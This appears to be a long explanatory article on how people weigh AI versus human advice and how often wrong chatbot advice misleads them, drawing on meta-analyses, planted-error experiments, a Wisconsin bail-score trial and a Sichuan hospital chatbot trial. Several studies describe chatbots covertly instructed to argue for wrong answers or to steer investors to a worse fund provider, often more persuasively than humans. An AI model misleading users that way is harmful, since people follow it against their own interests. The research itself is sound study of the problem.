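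Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on whose judgment the alternative is. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without practice rounds and let people choose whose estimate would determine their bonus. In that version, 88% chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, but only 66% chose it over their own. Some of what looks like aversion to algorithms is the ordinary preference for one's own opinion. That preference can't explain all of it, because in one experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues the alternative was a stranger's forecasts, and seeing the model's mistakes still turned people against it.

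Finally, choosing an adviser is different from weighing advice. Someone who would move her estimate 45% of the way towards an algorithm's may still keep her own if she has to pick one or the other. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice can always modify the advice it gives.

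Whether people prefer advice from AI or humans also depends on the task. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave people identical advice under an AI or a human label and told both groups that it was 80% accurate. With the AI label, people were about 6 percentage points more likely to change their answers when dating paintings, recognising cities or guessing incomes, but about 6 points less likely when identifying sarcasm. In each case they favoured the source that most participants thought would be better at the task. When people did change their answers, the label had no detectable effect on the size of the change.

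Chatbot users have often seen a chatbot make mistakes, but unlike the people who rejected the model, they aren't shown the right answer each time. They may never learn that a chatbot's advice about a pension or a mild symptom was wrong. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors they do not see. If they are right, aversion to algorithms protects people least from the mistakes that are hardest to notice.

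### What the combined studies show

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a human at the task and that the task doesn't require treating them as individuals.

The results fit this proposal on average. The meta-analysis measures preference by *d*, the average response to AI minus the average response to humans, divided by the standard deviation. When both conditions held, *d* was 0.27, favouring AI. Otherwise it was −0.50, favouring humans. Neither preference is overwhelming, since a random person responding to AI would be more favourable than a random person responding to a human about 58% of the time in the first case and about 36% in the second.

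The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* reports a check that divides the studies at the median on each question. Positive numbers favour AI.

| | Less need for personal treatment | More need for personal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | 0.20 | −0.36 |
| AI seems less capable | −0.70 | −0.40 |

Results vary widely around the average in each cell. Even in the top left cell, the range that should contain the results of 80% of similar new studies runs from −0.26 to 0.66, so a new study could easily find aversion there. Many of the studies also have little to do with advice, covering robot waiters, automated job interviews and self-driving cars instead. None of the articles is later than 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT.

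Another meta-analysis separates people who must act on advice from bystanders who only evaluate it. According to the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, bystanders showed no significant preference, while people who had to decide generally preferred human advice. For example, people rated health plans from an AI as highly as plans from a human, but were more likely to adopt the human's. The preference was weaker when the decision felt remote from people's own lives. That may be why Logg and colleagues found algorithm appreciation among people who had to decide, since the weight of a stranger in a photograph has little to do with most people's lives.

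The overall reluctance is small and seems to be shrinking. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) combined 287 results from about 119,000 people and found an average *d* of −0.15. People were more accepting of AI that advises than of AI that carries out a task itself. Acceptance rose by 0.02 per year of publication, after adjustment for other differences between the studies. At that rate the average reluctance would disappear in seven or eight years, but this is a crude forecast because the technology is changing so quickly. In the 2026 experiment on charitable giving described earlier, people already preferred the AI's advice to a human's.

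People also don't always use the source they prefer. Because people want personal treatment when it comes to their health, Qin and colleagues' account suggests that most would rather hear from a doctor. Yet a great many people discuss their health with ChatGPT, and a preference for doctors makes little difference when only the chatbot is available, such as in the middle of the night.

### A banker's name on the advice

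Most of these experiments used invented decisions or small stakes. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment run in 2021 in two branches of a large German savings bank. Customers decided whether to invest €100 in each of ten real personal loans, then received advice and decided again. The researchers picked some customers by lottery and paid them according to one of their decisions.

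One group received advice from an AI alone. A second received advice from a banker who had seen the AI's risk assessment and had the final say. A third received the banker's advice without learning that an AI was involved. The analysis covers 130 customers.

After adjustment for differences in the loans, the advice and the customers, final decisions matched the advice 15.5 percentage points more often with a banker involved than with the AI alone. The two groups did not always see the same advice, because the bankers sometimes departed from the AI. On the four loans for which the advice was identical, decisions matched it 79.2% of the time with a banker involved and 68.3% with the AI alone. This 11-point gap is a cleaner estimate of the effect of the banker's name, although it is based on only 87 people. Customers followed the banker about equally often whether or not they knew about the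 AI.

The banker's involvement did not improve the advice, since seven of the ten recommendations were right with or without the banker. Customers seemed to follow the banker mainly out of emotional trust, not because they expected better advice. A follow-up online experiment supported this explanation, and the effect was concentrated in the riskier loans. Yang and colleagues estimate that the banker's involvement raised customers' final payoffs by about 45%, but they warn that it could do harm where the AI is unreliable, by making people trust bad advice more.

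This matters for the common proposal to protect people from bad AI advice by having a human check it. If the human catches few errors, the main result may be that more people follow the bad advice that remains.

### The effect of the source and the effect of the advice

The experiments with labels keep the advice the same and change only whether it is attributed to an AI or a human. Because they don't include a comparison with having no advice, they estimate the effect of the apparent source and not of the advice itself. The apparent source can have little or no effect even when the advice has a large one.

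Someone who first guesses that the man in the photograph weighs 143 pounds, and who responds like the average participant, would raise her guess to 152 pounds if the advice is labeled as coming from an algorithm and to 149 if it is labeled as coming from a human. The difference in source accounts for only 3 of the 9 pounds she moves after seeing the advice labeled as an algorithm's. She would still have changed her guess if both labels had worked equally well.

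If the man with double vision would also have stayed at home after a nurse sent him the same reassuring reply, it made no difference that the reply came from a chatbot, though the reply itself may still have kept him at home.

Dietvorst's experiments differ slightly because the model and the human made different forecasts. They measure which forecaster people choose before seeing its forecast for the case. They also do not show how many people an algorithm's wrong advice would mislead.

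### From preferences to mistakes

To get from preferences to mistakes, we can break the number of people misled into three factors:

misled = people who consult the AI × share of them who get wrong advice × share of those who would have been right without it but follow it

The number rescued has the same structure:

rescued = people who consult the AI × share of them who get correct advice × share of those who would have been wrong without it but follow it

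This assumes that the decision is yes-or-no and that advice causes errors only when people follow wrong advice. Errors from misreading correct advice would need a separate term.

Aversion to algorithms can reduce the first factor, by keeping people away from the AI, or the third, by making them ignore its advice. Dietvorst's experiments are mostly about the first factor, and the experiments with labels are about the third. But the label experiments show only whether people follow an AI more or less than a human. Measuring how often people follow wrong advice requires experiments that give them wrong advice. People's preferences are not evidence about the second factor, which depends on the AI and on the questions people ask it.

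Suppose 1,000 people face a decision that 30% of them would get wrong on their own. The AI is wrong 20% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to theirs. If 800 people consult it, 160 get wrong advice. Of these, 112 would have been right without it, and if half of them follow the advice, 56 make a mistake because of it. The other 640 get correct advice. Of these, 192 would have been wrong without it, and if half of them follow the advice, 96 avoid a mistake.

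| | Consult the AI | Follow it when it disagrees with them | Misled | Rescued | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aversion | 800 | 50% | 56 | 96 | 260 |
| Fewer people consult | 400 | 50% | 28 | 48 | 280 |
| Fewer people follow | 800 | 25% | 28 | 48 | 280 |
| Both | 400 | 25% | 14 | 24 | 290 |

Without the AI there would be 300 errors. Aversion of both kinds raises total errors with the AI from 260 to 290, because it cuts the number rescued from 96 to 24 while cutting the number misled only from 56 to 14. Counting only the harm that AI advice causes would make this aversion look like a success.

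Whether aversion helps depends on how good the advice is. If people follow good and bad advice equally often, and their errors are unrelated to the AI's, then

change in errors = people who consult × share who follow × (AI's error rate − people's own error rate)

In the first row this is 800 × 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.3), or 40 fewer errors. If the AI were wrong 40% of the time instead, the same behaviour would produce 40 more errors, with 112 people misled and 72 rescued. Aversion would then be useful, because consulting the AI or following its advice half as often would halve the number of extra errors.

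People would do much better if they were averse only to wrong advice. If the 800 people followed correct advice 75% of the time and wrong advice 25% of the time, 28 would be misled, as in the two middle rows of the table, but 144 would be rescued. The experiments on aversion and appreciation mostly measure how much people listen to a source overall, so they can't show whether people follow correct advice more often than wrong advice.

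Each factor must also describe the people who are left after the previous step. A chatbot that is wrong about 5% of all questions may be wrong about 30% of the questions that people find hard enough to ask. Multiplying by 5% would then underestimate the number of people misled by a factor of six.

People who avoid the AI may ask someone else instead. Suppose the 400 people who stop consulting it in the second row each ask a friend. The friends are wrong 35% of the time, and people follow them half the time when they disagree. The friends mislead 49 people and rescue 39. The AI now misleads only 28 people instead of 56, but bad advice from either source misleads 77, and total errors rise to 290.

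## Experiments that give people wrong AI advice

The number of people an AI misleads depends on how often people follow wrong advice when they would have been right without it. Researchers usually measure this by arranging for a chatbot to give wrong answers. Some choose questions that the chatbot reliably gets wrong. Others secretly instruct it to argue for a wrong answer, or edit errors into its replies.

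### Why researchers plant errors

Marcoccia and colleagues point out that following good advice is usually rational. Suppose a chatbot answers 95% of the questions in some field correctly, and a woman who consults it would get 70% right on her own. She does better by accepting everything it tells her than by ignoring it. An observer who sees her accept a correct answer can't tell whether she checked it first, and can find out whether she checks answers only by seeing how she responds to wrong advice.

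A chatbot's natural errors are hard to study. A chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time would give wrong advice in only 50 of 1,000 answers, and those would probably concern harder questions, which people often get wrong on their own. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, avoided both problems by choosing at random, for each question, whether a chatbot would give the right answer or a wrong one. Some people therefore got right advice and others got wrong advice on the same question, so its difficulty could not explain the difference in their answers.

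Planted errors also make it easier to estimate how many people the advice misled. As described at the start, an experiment reveals only the difference between that number and the number rescued. When some of the advice is right and some is wrong, both numbers can be large. When all of it is wrong, it can rescue someone only indirectly, for example if a silly suggestion makes her think again. If that is rare, the rise in errors is close to the number misled.

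Because the researchers decide how often the advice is wrong, these experiments show what people do with wrong advice, but not how much of it they get in ordinary life.

### Wrong advice compared with no advice

Marcoccia and colleagues asked people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian cartoon. Chatbots trained mainly on text often invent answers to such questions. In the last four of the five experiments, people who used the AI saw one of three stored answers from StepFun's model Step 3.5 Flash. With no money at stake, people without AI said "I don't know" to between 17% and 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment, compared with between 1% and 6% for people with AI.

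The last three experiments also recorded accuracy. When nothing was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and said "I don't know" to about 28%, while people with AI answered 9.2% correctly and said "I don't know" to about 1%. The share of wrong answers rose from about 45% without AI to 89% with it. Roughly three-fifths of that increase came from people saying "I don't know" less often, and the rest came from fewer right answers. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

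Showing the advice automatically rather than on request made little difference, probably because people who had to ask for it did so on an average of more than five of the six questions.

Most people seem to have copied the AI. Nearly all of its stored answers were wrong, but one of the three about the turtle was "green", which the marking scheme accepted, and one about a football kit was partly right. Someone who copied every answer would have scored between 6% and 11%, depending on how the markers treated the kit answer. People with AI and no money at stake scored between 7% and 11%.

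People can't work out the colour of a cartoon turtle by reasoning, so they have little to check the advice against on these questions. Shaw and Nave instead used seven reasoning puzzles, whose answers people can check. The puzzles came from an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

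In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one. They were also more confident overall than people working alone (77% against 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

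Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, studied a choice between investments. Participants decided how much play money to put into an index fund in each of six periods, then chose between two providers of the same fund. Provider A charged 2 units on every purchase and 9% of the final value. Provider B charged 6 units and 3%. Someone who invests *x* units each period ends up with

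(*x* − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee) × growth of the index

Investments grow at the same rate with both providers, so the market doesn't affect which one is better. Someone who invests 100 units gets 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 from A and 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 from B, each multiplied by the growth, so B is better. Below about 67 units, A is better. One choice is therefore wrong whatever a person thinks about risk, which was not true of the pension advice in the South Korean experiment.

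With no advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better provider. Other investors had to exchange at least one message with a chatbot that researchers had instructed to promote a randomly chosen provider. When the chatbot promoted the better provider, 87.2% chose correctly, but only 34.4% did when it promoted the worse one.

| | Wrong without AI | Wrong with wrong AI advice | Rise (percentage points) |
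|---|---|---|---|
| Film details, no money at stake | 44.7% | 89.3% | 44.6 |
| Reasoning puzzles, first experiment | 54.2% | 68.5% | 14.3 |
| Choice of fund provider | 36.3% | 65.6% | 29.3 |

The rise is smallest for the puzzles partly because people often didn't look at the advice. They opened the chat for only 53% of the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong. If the chatbot had no effect when the chat stayed closed, the rise for the puzzles on which people opened it was 14.3 / 0.53, or about 27 points, close to the figure for the fund providers. That assumption looks reasonable, because in Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people who used the chatbot once or never did about as well as people without it.

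### Why the rate of following is not the rate of harm

When people in the first puzzle experiment consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. The share of wrong answers rose by only 14 percentage points, so the 79.8% figure overstates how many decisions the advice made wrong.

For every 1,000 puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, people consulted it on 528 and gave its wrong answer on 421. Yet they made only 143 more errors than they would have made without a chatbot. If the wrong advice prevented no errors, it caused about 143, or a third of the 421. On the other two-thirds, people would have been wrong anyway, often with the same answer, because the chatbot gave the wrong answer that people working alone are most likely to give.

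Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Across their three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed its answer 73.2% of the time, and Shaw and Nave count all of these cases as surrender. This probably overstates how often people stopped thinking. Someone who wrongly works out that the ball in the bat-and-ball puzzle costs 10 cents, then asks the chatbot to check and is told "10 cents", has followed wrong advice, but she thought about the puzzle and the chatbot didn't change her answer. The experiments didn't record people's first answers, so there is no way to distinguish her from someone who never tried to solve it.

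By the same reasoning, if no investor in the fund experiment reacted against the chatbot's advice, more than half of those who chose the worse provider after the chatbot recommended it would have chosen it anyway.

The rate at which people follow wrong advice and the number of people it misleads can move in opposite directions. In the third puzzle experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some people for right answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. Everyone also did one puzzle without the chatbot for comparison.

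| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, when they consulted the chatbot | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Right with no chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Right when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Loss from wrong advice (percentage points) | 11.7 | 18.7 |

Payment and feedback made people much more willing to reject wrong advice, and Shaw and Nave conclude that they reduce surrender. But they also made people better at solving the puzzles alone, so more people would have been right without the advice. The measured loss from wrong advice did not shrink. It rose from 11.7 to 18.7, though that difference is small enough to be chance. People who received payment and feedback still ended up with more right answers.

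A wrong decision can also cost very little. An investor who put in 100 units per period and chose the worse provider lost about 2% of the fund's final value, or roughly 6 pence of real money on average.

### Rewards, haste and warnings

Marcoccia and colleagues also tested rewards by paying some participants 10 cents for each right answer and taking away 10 cents for each wrong one. Answering "I don't know" did not change their pay. In the last two experiments, the researchers repeated these terms beside every question.

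| | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", AI | Right, no AI | Right, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Advice on request, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Automatic advice, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Automatic advice, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Money improved accuracy only for people with AI. Those without it were already doing about as well as they could, while those with it had been accepting answers they could sometimes have improved. The researchers conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgement, not their ability to. That may be right, but they did not record whether people looked the answers up elsewhere, so some of the improvement may have come from a search engine or a better chatbot.

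The incentive was still far too weak to make people cautious enough. At the rates in the second row, someone without AI would lose about 3 cents over the six questions. Someone with AI would lose about 36 cents, and would have done better to leave every question blank.

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. They made more mistakes, but the time limit did not make wrong advice noticeably more damaging. By Shaw and Nave's estimate, the limit lowered accuracy by 13.5 percentage points when people had no chatbot and by 11.3 points when the chatbot was wrong. Trust in AI mattered more. People who said they trusted it consulted the chatbot more often and were more likely to follow it when it was wrong, while people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were better at resisting wrong answers.

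Greubel and colleagues expected investors to be more sceptical if they knew the adviser had an interest in their decision. They told one group of investors that the chatbot came from their bank, and that another participant, who represented the bank, would receive a bonus depending on which provider the investor chose. The disclosure had no detectable effect. When the chatbot promoted the worse provider, 35.2% of this group chose correctly, compared with 34.4% of those who were not told.

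Investors learned from the warning that the bank might gain from their decision, but not which choice would earn the bonus, so a suspicious investor couldn't tell which way to correct. A warning that the bank earned more from one named provider might have worked better.

Another group took advice from human participants, who earned a £2.50 commission if the investor chose the provider they were promoting. When a human promoted the worse provider, 48.8% of investors still chose correctly, so humans misled fewer people than the chatbot did. Humans also helped fewer people when they promoted the better provider, with 80.1% of investors choosing correctly, compared with 90.0% for the bank's chatbot. Working financial advisers came closer to the chatbot but did not match it.

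The reason for the gap is unclear. The chatbot and the human advisers used similar arguments and gave clear recommendations about equally often. When the researchers had a language model rate how persuasive each conversation was, its ratings accounted for a considerable part of the gap. But the same model had played the adviser, so its ratings may be biased toward its own style.

### Correct advice and search engines as comparators

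*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The recommendations were unchanged for half of the physicians. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician.

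Three graders, who did not know which group a physician was in, scored the reasoning behind each diagnosis. Physicians who saw unchanged recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those who saw the errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). Physicians who saw the errors also had the right leading diagnosis less often, by an adjusted 18 points. If these scores average all six cases, and the errors did not lower scores in the three unaltered cases, the average loss in the altered cases was about twice as large.

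*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared physicians who received some wrong AI advice with physicians who received only correct AI advice. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether physicians who saw the errors did worse than they would have alone. They may even have done better, since half of the recommendations they received were still correct. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour AI course, so the trial can't show whether the training helped, only that it did not make them immune to wrong advice.

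In the fund experiment, wrong advice from the neutral chatbot lowered the share of correct choices by 29 percentage points compared with no advice, and by 53 points compared with correct advice. The larger figure includes the benefit those investors would have gotten from correct advice. The physicians' 14-point difference likewise combines any harm from the errors with the loss of good advice, and the trial cannot separate the two.

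Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom written medical scenarios. Participants were asked which conditions might explain the symptoms and what kind of care the patient needed, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Some had to use one of three language models. The others used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. The researchers planted no errors, so any wrong advice the models gave was their own.

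People with a model chose the right level of care about as often as people with their usual sources, and only 43% of choices were right overall. The models could still have led up to 43% of people to choose wrongly when they would have chosen correctly with their usual sources, as long as they helped equally many who would otherwise have chosen wrongly. People with their usual sources did better at naming a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times as high.

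The conversations show that people can make bad decisions after getting AI advice without having trusted it too much. The models mentioned at least one relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, but fewer than 35% of people's final answers included one. On average a model suggested 2.2 conditions, of which a third were relevant, and people were only slightly better than chance at choosing among them. An experiment in which all the advice is wrong can't detect this failure to use good advice.

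Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, when AI overviews were still uncommon in search results, so their comparison between people with and without AI advice was clearer than it would be today.

### From planted errors to everyday ones

The most obvious objection to planted errors is that there are too many of them. Nobody would keep using a chatbot that was wrong about half of all questions. But the results can be adjusted for this, because experiments that include right advice, wrong advice and no advice let us work out what a better chatbot would do. If *q* is the share of its answers that are right, then in the first puzzle experiment

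accuracy with the chatbot = *q* × 71.0% + (1 − *q*) × 31.5%

When *q* is 36%, this equals the 45.8% that people managed alone, so any chatbot that is right more than 36% of the time improves the average result. For the fund providers, the same calculation gives a break-even point of 55%. The puzzle figure is lower partly because most of the chatbot's errors were ones people would have made themselves.

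A chatbot that was right 95% of the time would raise people's accuracy on the puzzles to 69%. It would also get 50 of every 1,000 puzzles wrong, which would cause about 7 extra errors at the rate seen in the experiment. The 69% and the 7 errors both assume that people would treat a reliable chatbot like one that is wrong half the time, but they would probably consult it more often and check it less. In the worst case, people would accept every answer, and the 50 wrong ones would cause 23 extra errors, because people would have solved 23 of those puzzles alone.

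Some evidence suggests that people become less wary of an AI assistant after it has given them good advice. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answered questions about videos with an AI assistant's help. For some, a deceptive assistant replaced it without notice in the third and last round. Among people who had not watched the relevant part of the video, accuracy fell to around 20%, while confidence barely changed. But these people had little other information, so they might have believed an assistant that had never helped them before.

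Better models give wrong advice less often, but each error may mislead more people. On the puzzles, the gain in accuracy would eventually outweigh the added trust. A chatbot that was wrong 1% of the time would cause fewer than 5 extra errors per 1,000 puzzles even if users believed every answer. The chatbot that was right 95% of the time caused 7, among more careful users.

Models have improved a lot since these experiments. The puzzle experiments and the trial in Pakistan both used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried their film questions on three newer models in July 2026, all three failed on the hardest question, about the car one character drives, but often got the other five right. Someone who asked one of those models would have received much better advice than the participants did.

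Natural errors are not always rare, though. When Bean and colleagues gave their models the full scenarios directly, the models chose the right level of care only 56% of the time on average. Being one step off on the five-point scale counted as wrong, and newer models would probably do better. But in the test described earlier, ChatGPT Health, launched in 2026, still gave recommendations that were not urgent enough in about half of the emergencies. For some questions, an experiment in which half of the advice is wrong may therefore be more realistic than it seems.

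A harder problem is that planted errors may differ from natural ones. When Greubel and colleagues neutrally asked the model behind their chatbot which provider was better, it chose correctly in 99% of 1,000 tests, so the chatbot's wrong advice did not come from confusion about the fees. Their results are good evidence about what a company could do by instructing its chatbot to sell an inferior product, but weaker evidence about unintended mistakes, which a chatbot might defend less skilfully or withdraw when questioned.

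When researchers plant an error in AI advice, they also remove the person's own part in producing it. In Bean and colleagues' study, two people described nearly the same terrible headache, stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in the scenario came from bleeding around the brain. Only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. The model told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Someone who doesn't know which symptom matters is more likely to get wrong advice and perhaps less able to recognise it. Assigning wrong advice at random removes this link, so these experiments may underestimate how often natural errors mislead the people who receive them.

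The last difference is what people stand to lose. The experiments offered pennies, a small bonus or a flat fee, and the patients were fictional. Many people would take more care with a real illness or their own savings, and the small rewards that Marcoccia and colleagues offered did reduce copying a little. But a real decision also brings fear and wishful thinking. The man with double vision had far more at stake than any of these participants, and he hoped to hear that he could stay at home. No experiment of this kind could reproduce his situation, because deliberately giving wrong advice to someone who might be having a stroke would be unethical.

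## Field experiments in courts, clinics and everyday life

In some field experiments, researchers choose at random who gets an AI's ordinary advice, good and bad together, instead of planting errors in it. The decisions are real and the errors occur naturally, but researchers often don't know which advice was wrong, and sometimes can't tell which decisions were wrong.

### A judge in Wisconsin

In the Dane County bail trial, the judge could set cash bail or release people on a signed promise to return to court. The scoring formula, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that a person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A second formula turns these ratings into a recommendation for or against cash bail. These formulas are much simpler than a chatbot, but the trial's method would work for any adviser.

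In the trial described by Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, court staff calculated the score in every case but gave the judge a printout only when the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in order, and prosecutors could not manipulate them. The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's job, family or record. The analyses so far cover one hearing for each of 1,891 people, about 40% of the cases in the trial, so the results are provisional.

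Ben-Michael and colleagues give the counts behind the agreement rates mentioned at the start, with "released" meaning released without cash bail.

| Recommendation and decision | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Release recommended, judge released | 510 | 543 |
| Release recommended, judge set bail | 89 | 70 |
| Bail recommended, judge released | 195 | 162 |
| Bail recommended, judge set bail | 149 | 173 |
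| All cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |

Seeing the score raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). If seeing a recommendation never led the judge to decide against it, about 93% of the 716 matches in the right-hand column would have happened anyway. Without that assumption the share could be lower, but not below 60%, because the judge disagreed with only 30.1% of the unseen recommendations, and seeing the score cannot have turned disagreement into agreement in a larger share of cases than that.

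Seeing the score moved decisions toward the formula's recommendation. When the formula recommended bail, the share of people who got bail rose from 43% without the score to 52% with it. When it recommended release, the share released rose from 85% to 89%. These shifts cancelled out, so the overall bail rate hardly changed, at 25.2% without the score and 25.6% with it.

### Counting errors that nobody can see

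A judge deciding on bail can make two kinds of mistake. The judge can release somebody who then commits a crime, which the court will probably find out about, or demand bail from somebody who would have behaved well without it. Nobody can observe the second mistake directly, because once the judge sets bail, nobody sees what the person would have done without it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, since the judge's decisions determine which outcomes get recorded.

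Ben-Michael and colleagues show that an experiment can still measure how much showing the judge the score changes the number of mistakes, if two conditions hold. First, the experiment must randomise whether the judge sees the score, so that the people in the two groups are alike on average, including in how many would behave well if released. Second, the score must affect what an arrested person does only through the judge's decision. This condition would fail if the judge told people their scores and the news changed their behaviour.

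Under these conditions, the share of people who would behave well if released is the same in both groups. The judge either releases such a person, which the researchers can see, or sets needless bail, which they can't. Every extra well-behaved person released therefore means one fewer needless bail:

change in needless bail = −(change in people released who behave well)

The counts in Imai and colleagues, from an earlier version of the data, show how this works for new crimes.

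| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, committed a new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) | −1.1 |
| Released, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) | +0.7 |
| Bail set | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) | +0.4 |

Mistaken releases fell by 1.1 points. Well-behaved releases rose by 0.7 points, so needless bail must have fallen by 0.7 points. Total errors therefore fell by a little under 2 points. The method gives only the change, and nobody knows how many of the 238 bail decisions in the first column were needless, which could be anywhere from almost none to all of them.

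A fall of 2 points could easily be due to chance, because the margin of error calculated from these counts is roughly 7 points either way. The full analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues, which adjusts for differences between the cases, also found no significant change in either kind of mistake. The score could still have made the judge a few points better or worse, or misled the judge in some cases and helped in a similar number of others.

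Following the score more closely would probably not have helped. By itself, the formula would have set bail in 36% of cases, while the judge set it in 25%. The formula alone decided no one's bail, so the researchers could calculate only upper and lower limits on its error rate, but these show that it would have set needless bail significantly more often than the judge did. Llama 3, an open language model, was also too harsh when given the same information. The judge's frequent disagreement with the score therefore looks like good judgement.

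The definition of a mistake is slightly biased toward bail, however, because it counts bail as correct whenever the person would have offended if released without it. That includes people who pay the bail, go free and offend anyway.

### Patients who consulted a chatbot first

In the Wisconsin trial, the person who saw the advice also made the decision. In the Chinese hospital trial described at the start, patients got the advice but doctors wrote the prescriptions, so the advice could affect prescriptions only through what patients told their doctors. Of the surveyed patients who had used the chatbot, 81% said they told their doctor about it.

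Chen and colleagues ran the trial in Sichuan in June and early July 2025. When a patient booked an appointment online, the hospital's system decided at random whether to send a link to the chatbot. The main comparison is between 5,828 visits with access and 5,838 visits to the same doctors without it. Patients used the chatbot before 998 (17.1%) of the visits with access.

In the conversation logs, the chatbot added a warning or advised against antibiotics 88% of the times it mentioned them, but it recommended diagnostic tests without any caution 94.5% of the times it mentioned those. It usually raised these subjects itself. Patients mentioned medication in 11% of their messages, while the chatbot brought it up in 59% of its replies.

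The doctors' decisions moved in the same directions.

| Visits that included | Average rate | Effect of offering the chatbot (points) | Effect of using it (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | 87% | −4.6 | −26.7 |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 18% | −2.2 | −12.9 |
| Antibiotics | 13% | −1.5 | −8.9 |
| A diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 | +16.1 |

Offering patients the chatbot cut prescriptions by about 10 points among doctors who said that patients' outside medical knowledge was very helpful, compared with 3.5 points among other doctors. This fits the idea that the advice affected prescribing through what patients said or asked for.

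### From the offer to the use

Patients who used the chatbot differed from those who didn't, so comparing the two groups doesn't give a reliable estimate of its effect. Users were younger, more often male and employed, and more likely to be on their first visit of the month. Of those first visits, 81% ended in a prescription, compared with 87% of all visits, so users would probably have received fewer prescriptions even if the chatbot had no effect.

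The last column of the table avoids this problem by relying only on the random offer, which economists call an instrumental variable. The effect of the offer is an average over people who used the chatbot and people who ignored it:

effect of offer = share who use it × effect of using it + share who ignore it × effect of an ignored offer

If an ignored offer has no effect, the second part is zero, leaving the original division, −4.6 / 0.171, or about −27 points.

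This calculation needs four assumptions, and three of them are fairly safe in this trial. The hospital made the offers at random. The offer increased use from zero to 17%. Nobody avoided the chatbot because of the offer, since patients without an offer had no access to it. For the same reason, the complier effect describes everyone who used the chatbot after an offer.

The remaining assumption, that ignored offers had no effect, is less certain. The hospital also sent these patients a message encouraging them to use the tool before their visit, and someone who never opened the link might still have prepared some questions or asked a different chatbot. If ignored offers lowered prescriptions by 1 point, the effect of using the chatbot would be −22 points instead of −27. Dividing by 0.171 magnifies any bias from ignored offers nearly sixfold. It magnifies random error by the same factor, so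 the 95% confidence interval is about −5.8 to −3.4 points for the effect of the offer but about −34 to −19 points for the effect of use.

The hospital could withhold its own chatbot from the control group, but it couldn't stop those patients from using other AI tools. Their doctors guessed that 16% of them had used one before their visit. That may be an overestimate, but if some of them did, the trial compares the hospital's chatbot with a mixture of no AI and other AI.

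Other chatbots might have had similar effects on testing but different effects on prescriptions. Chen and colleagues sent the patients' first messages to six well-known models. When the models mentioned tests, each recommended them without caution at least 92% of the time. For medication, that share ranged from 10% to 56% across the models.

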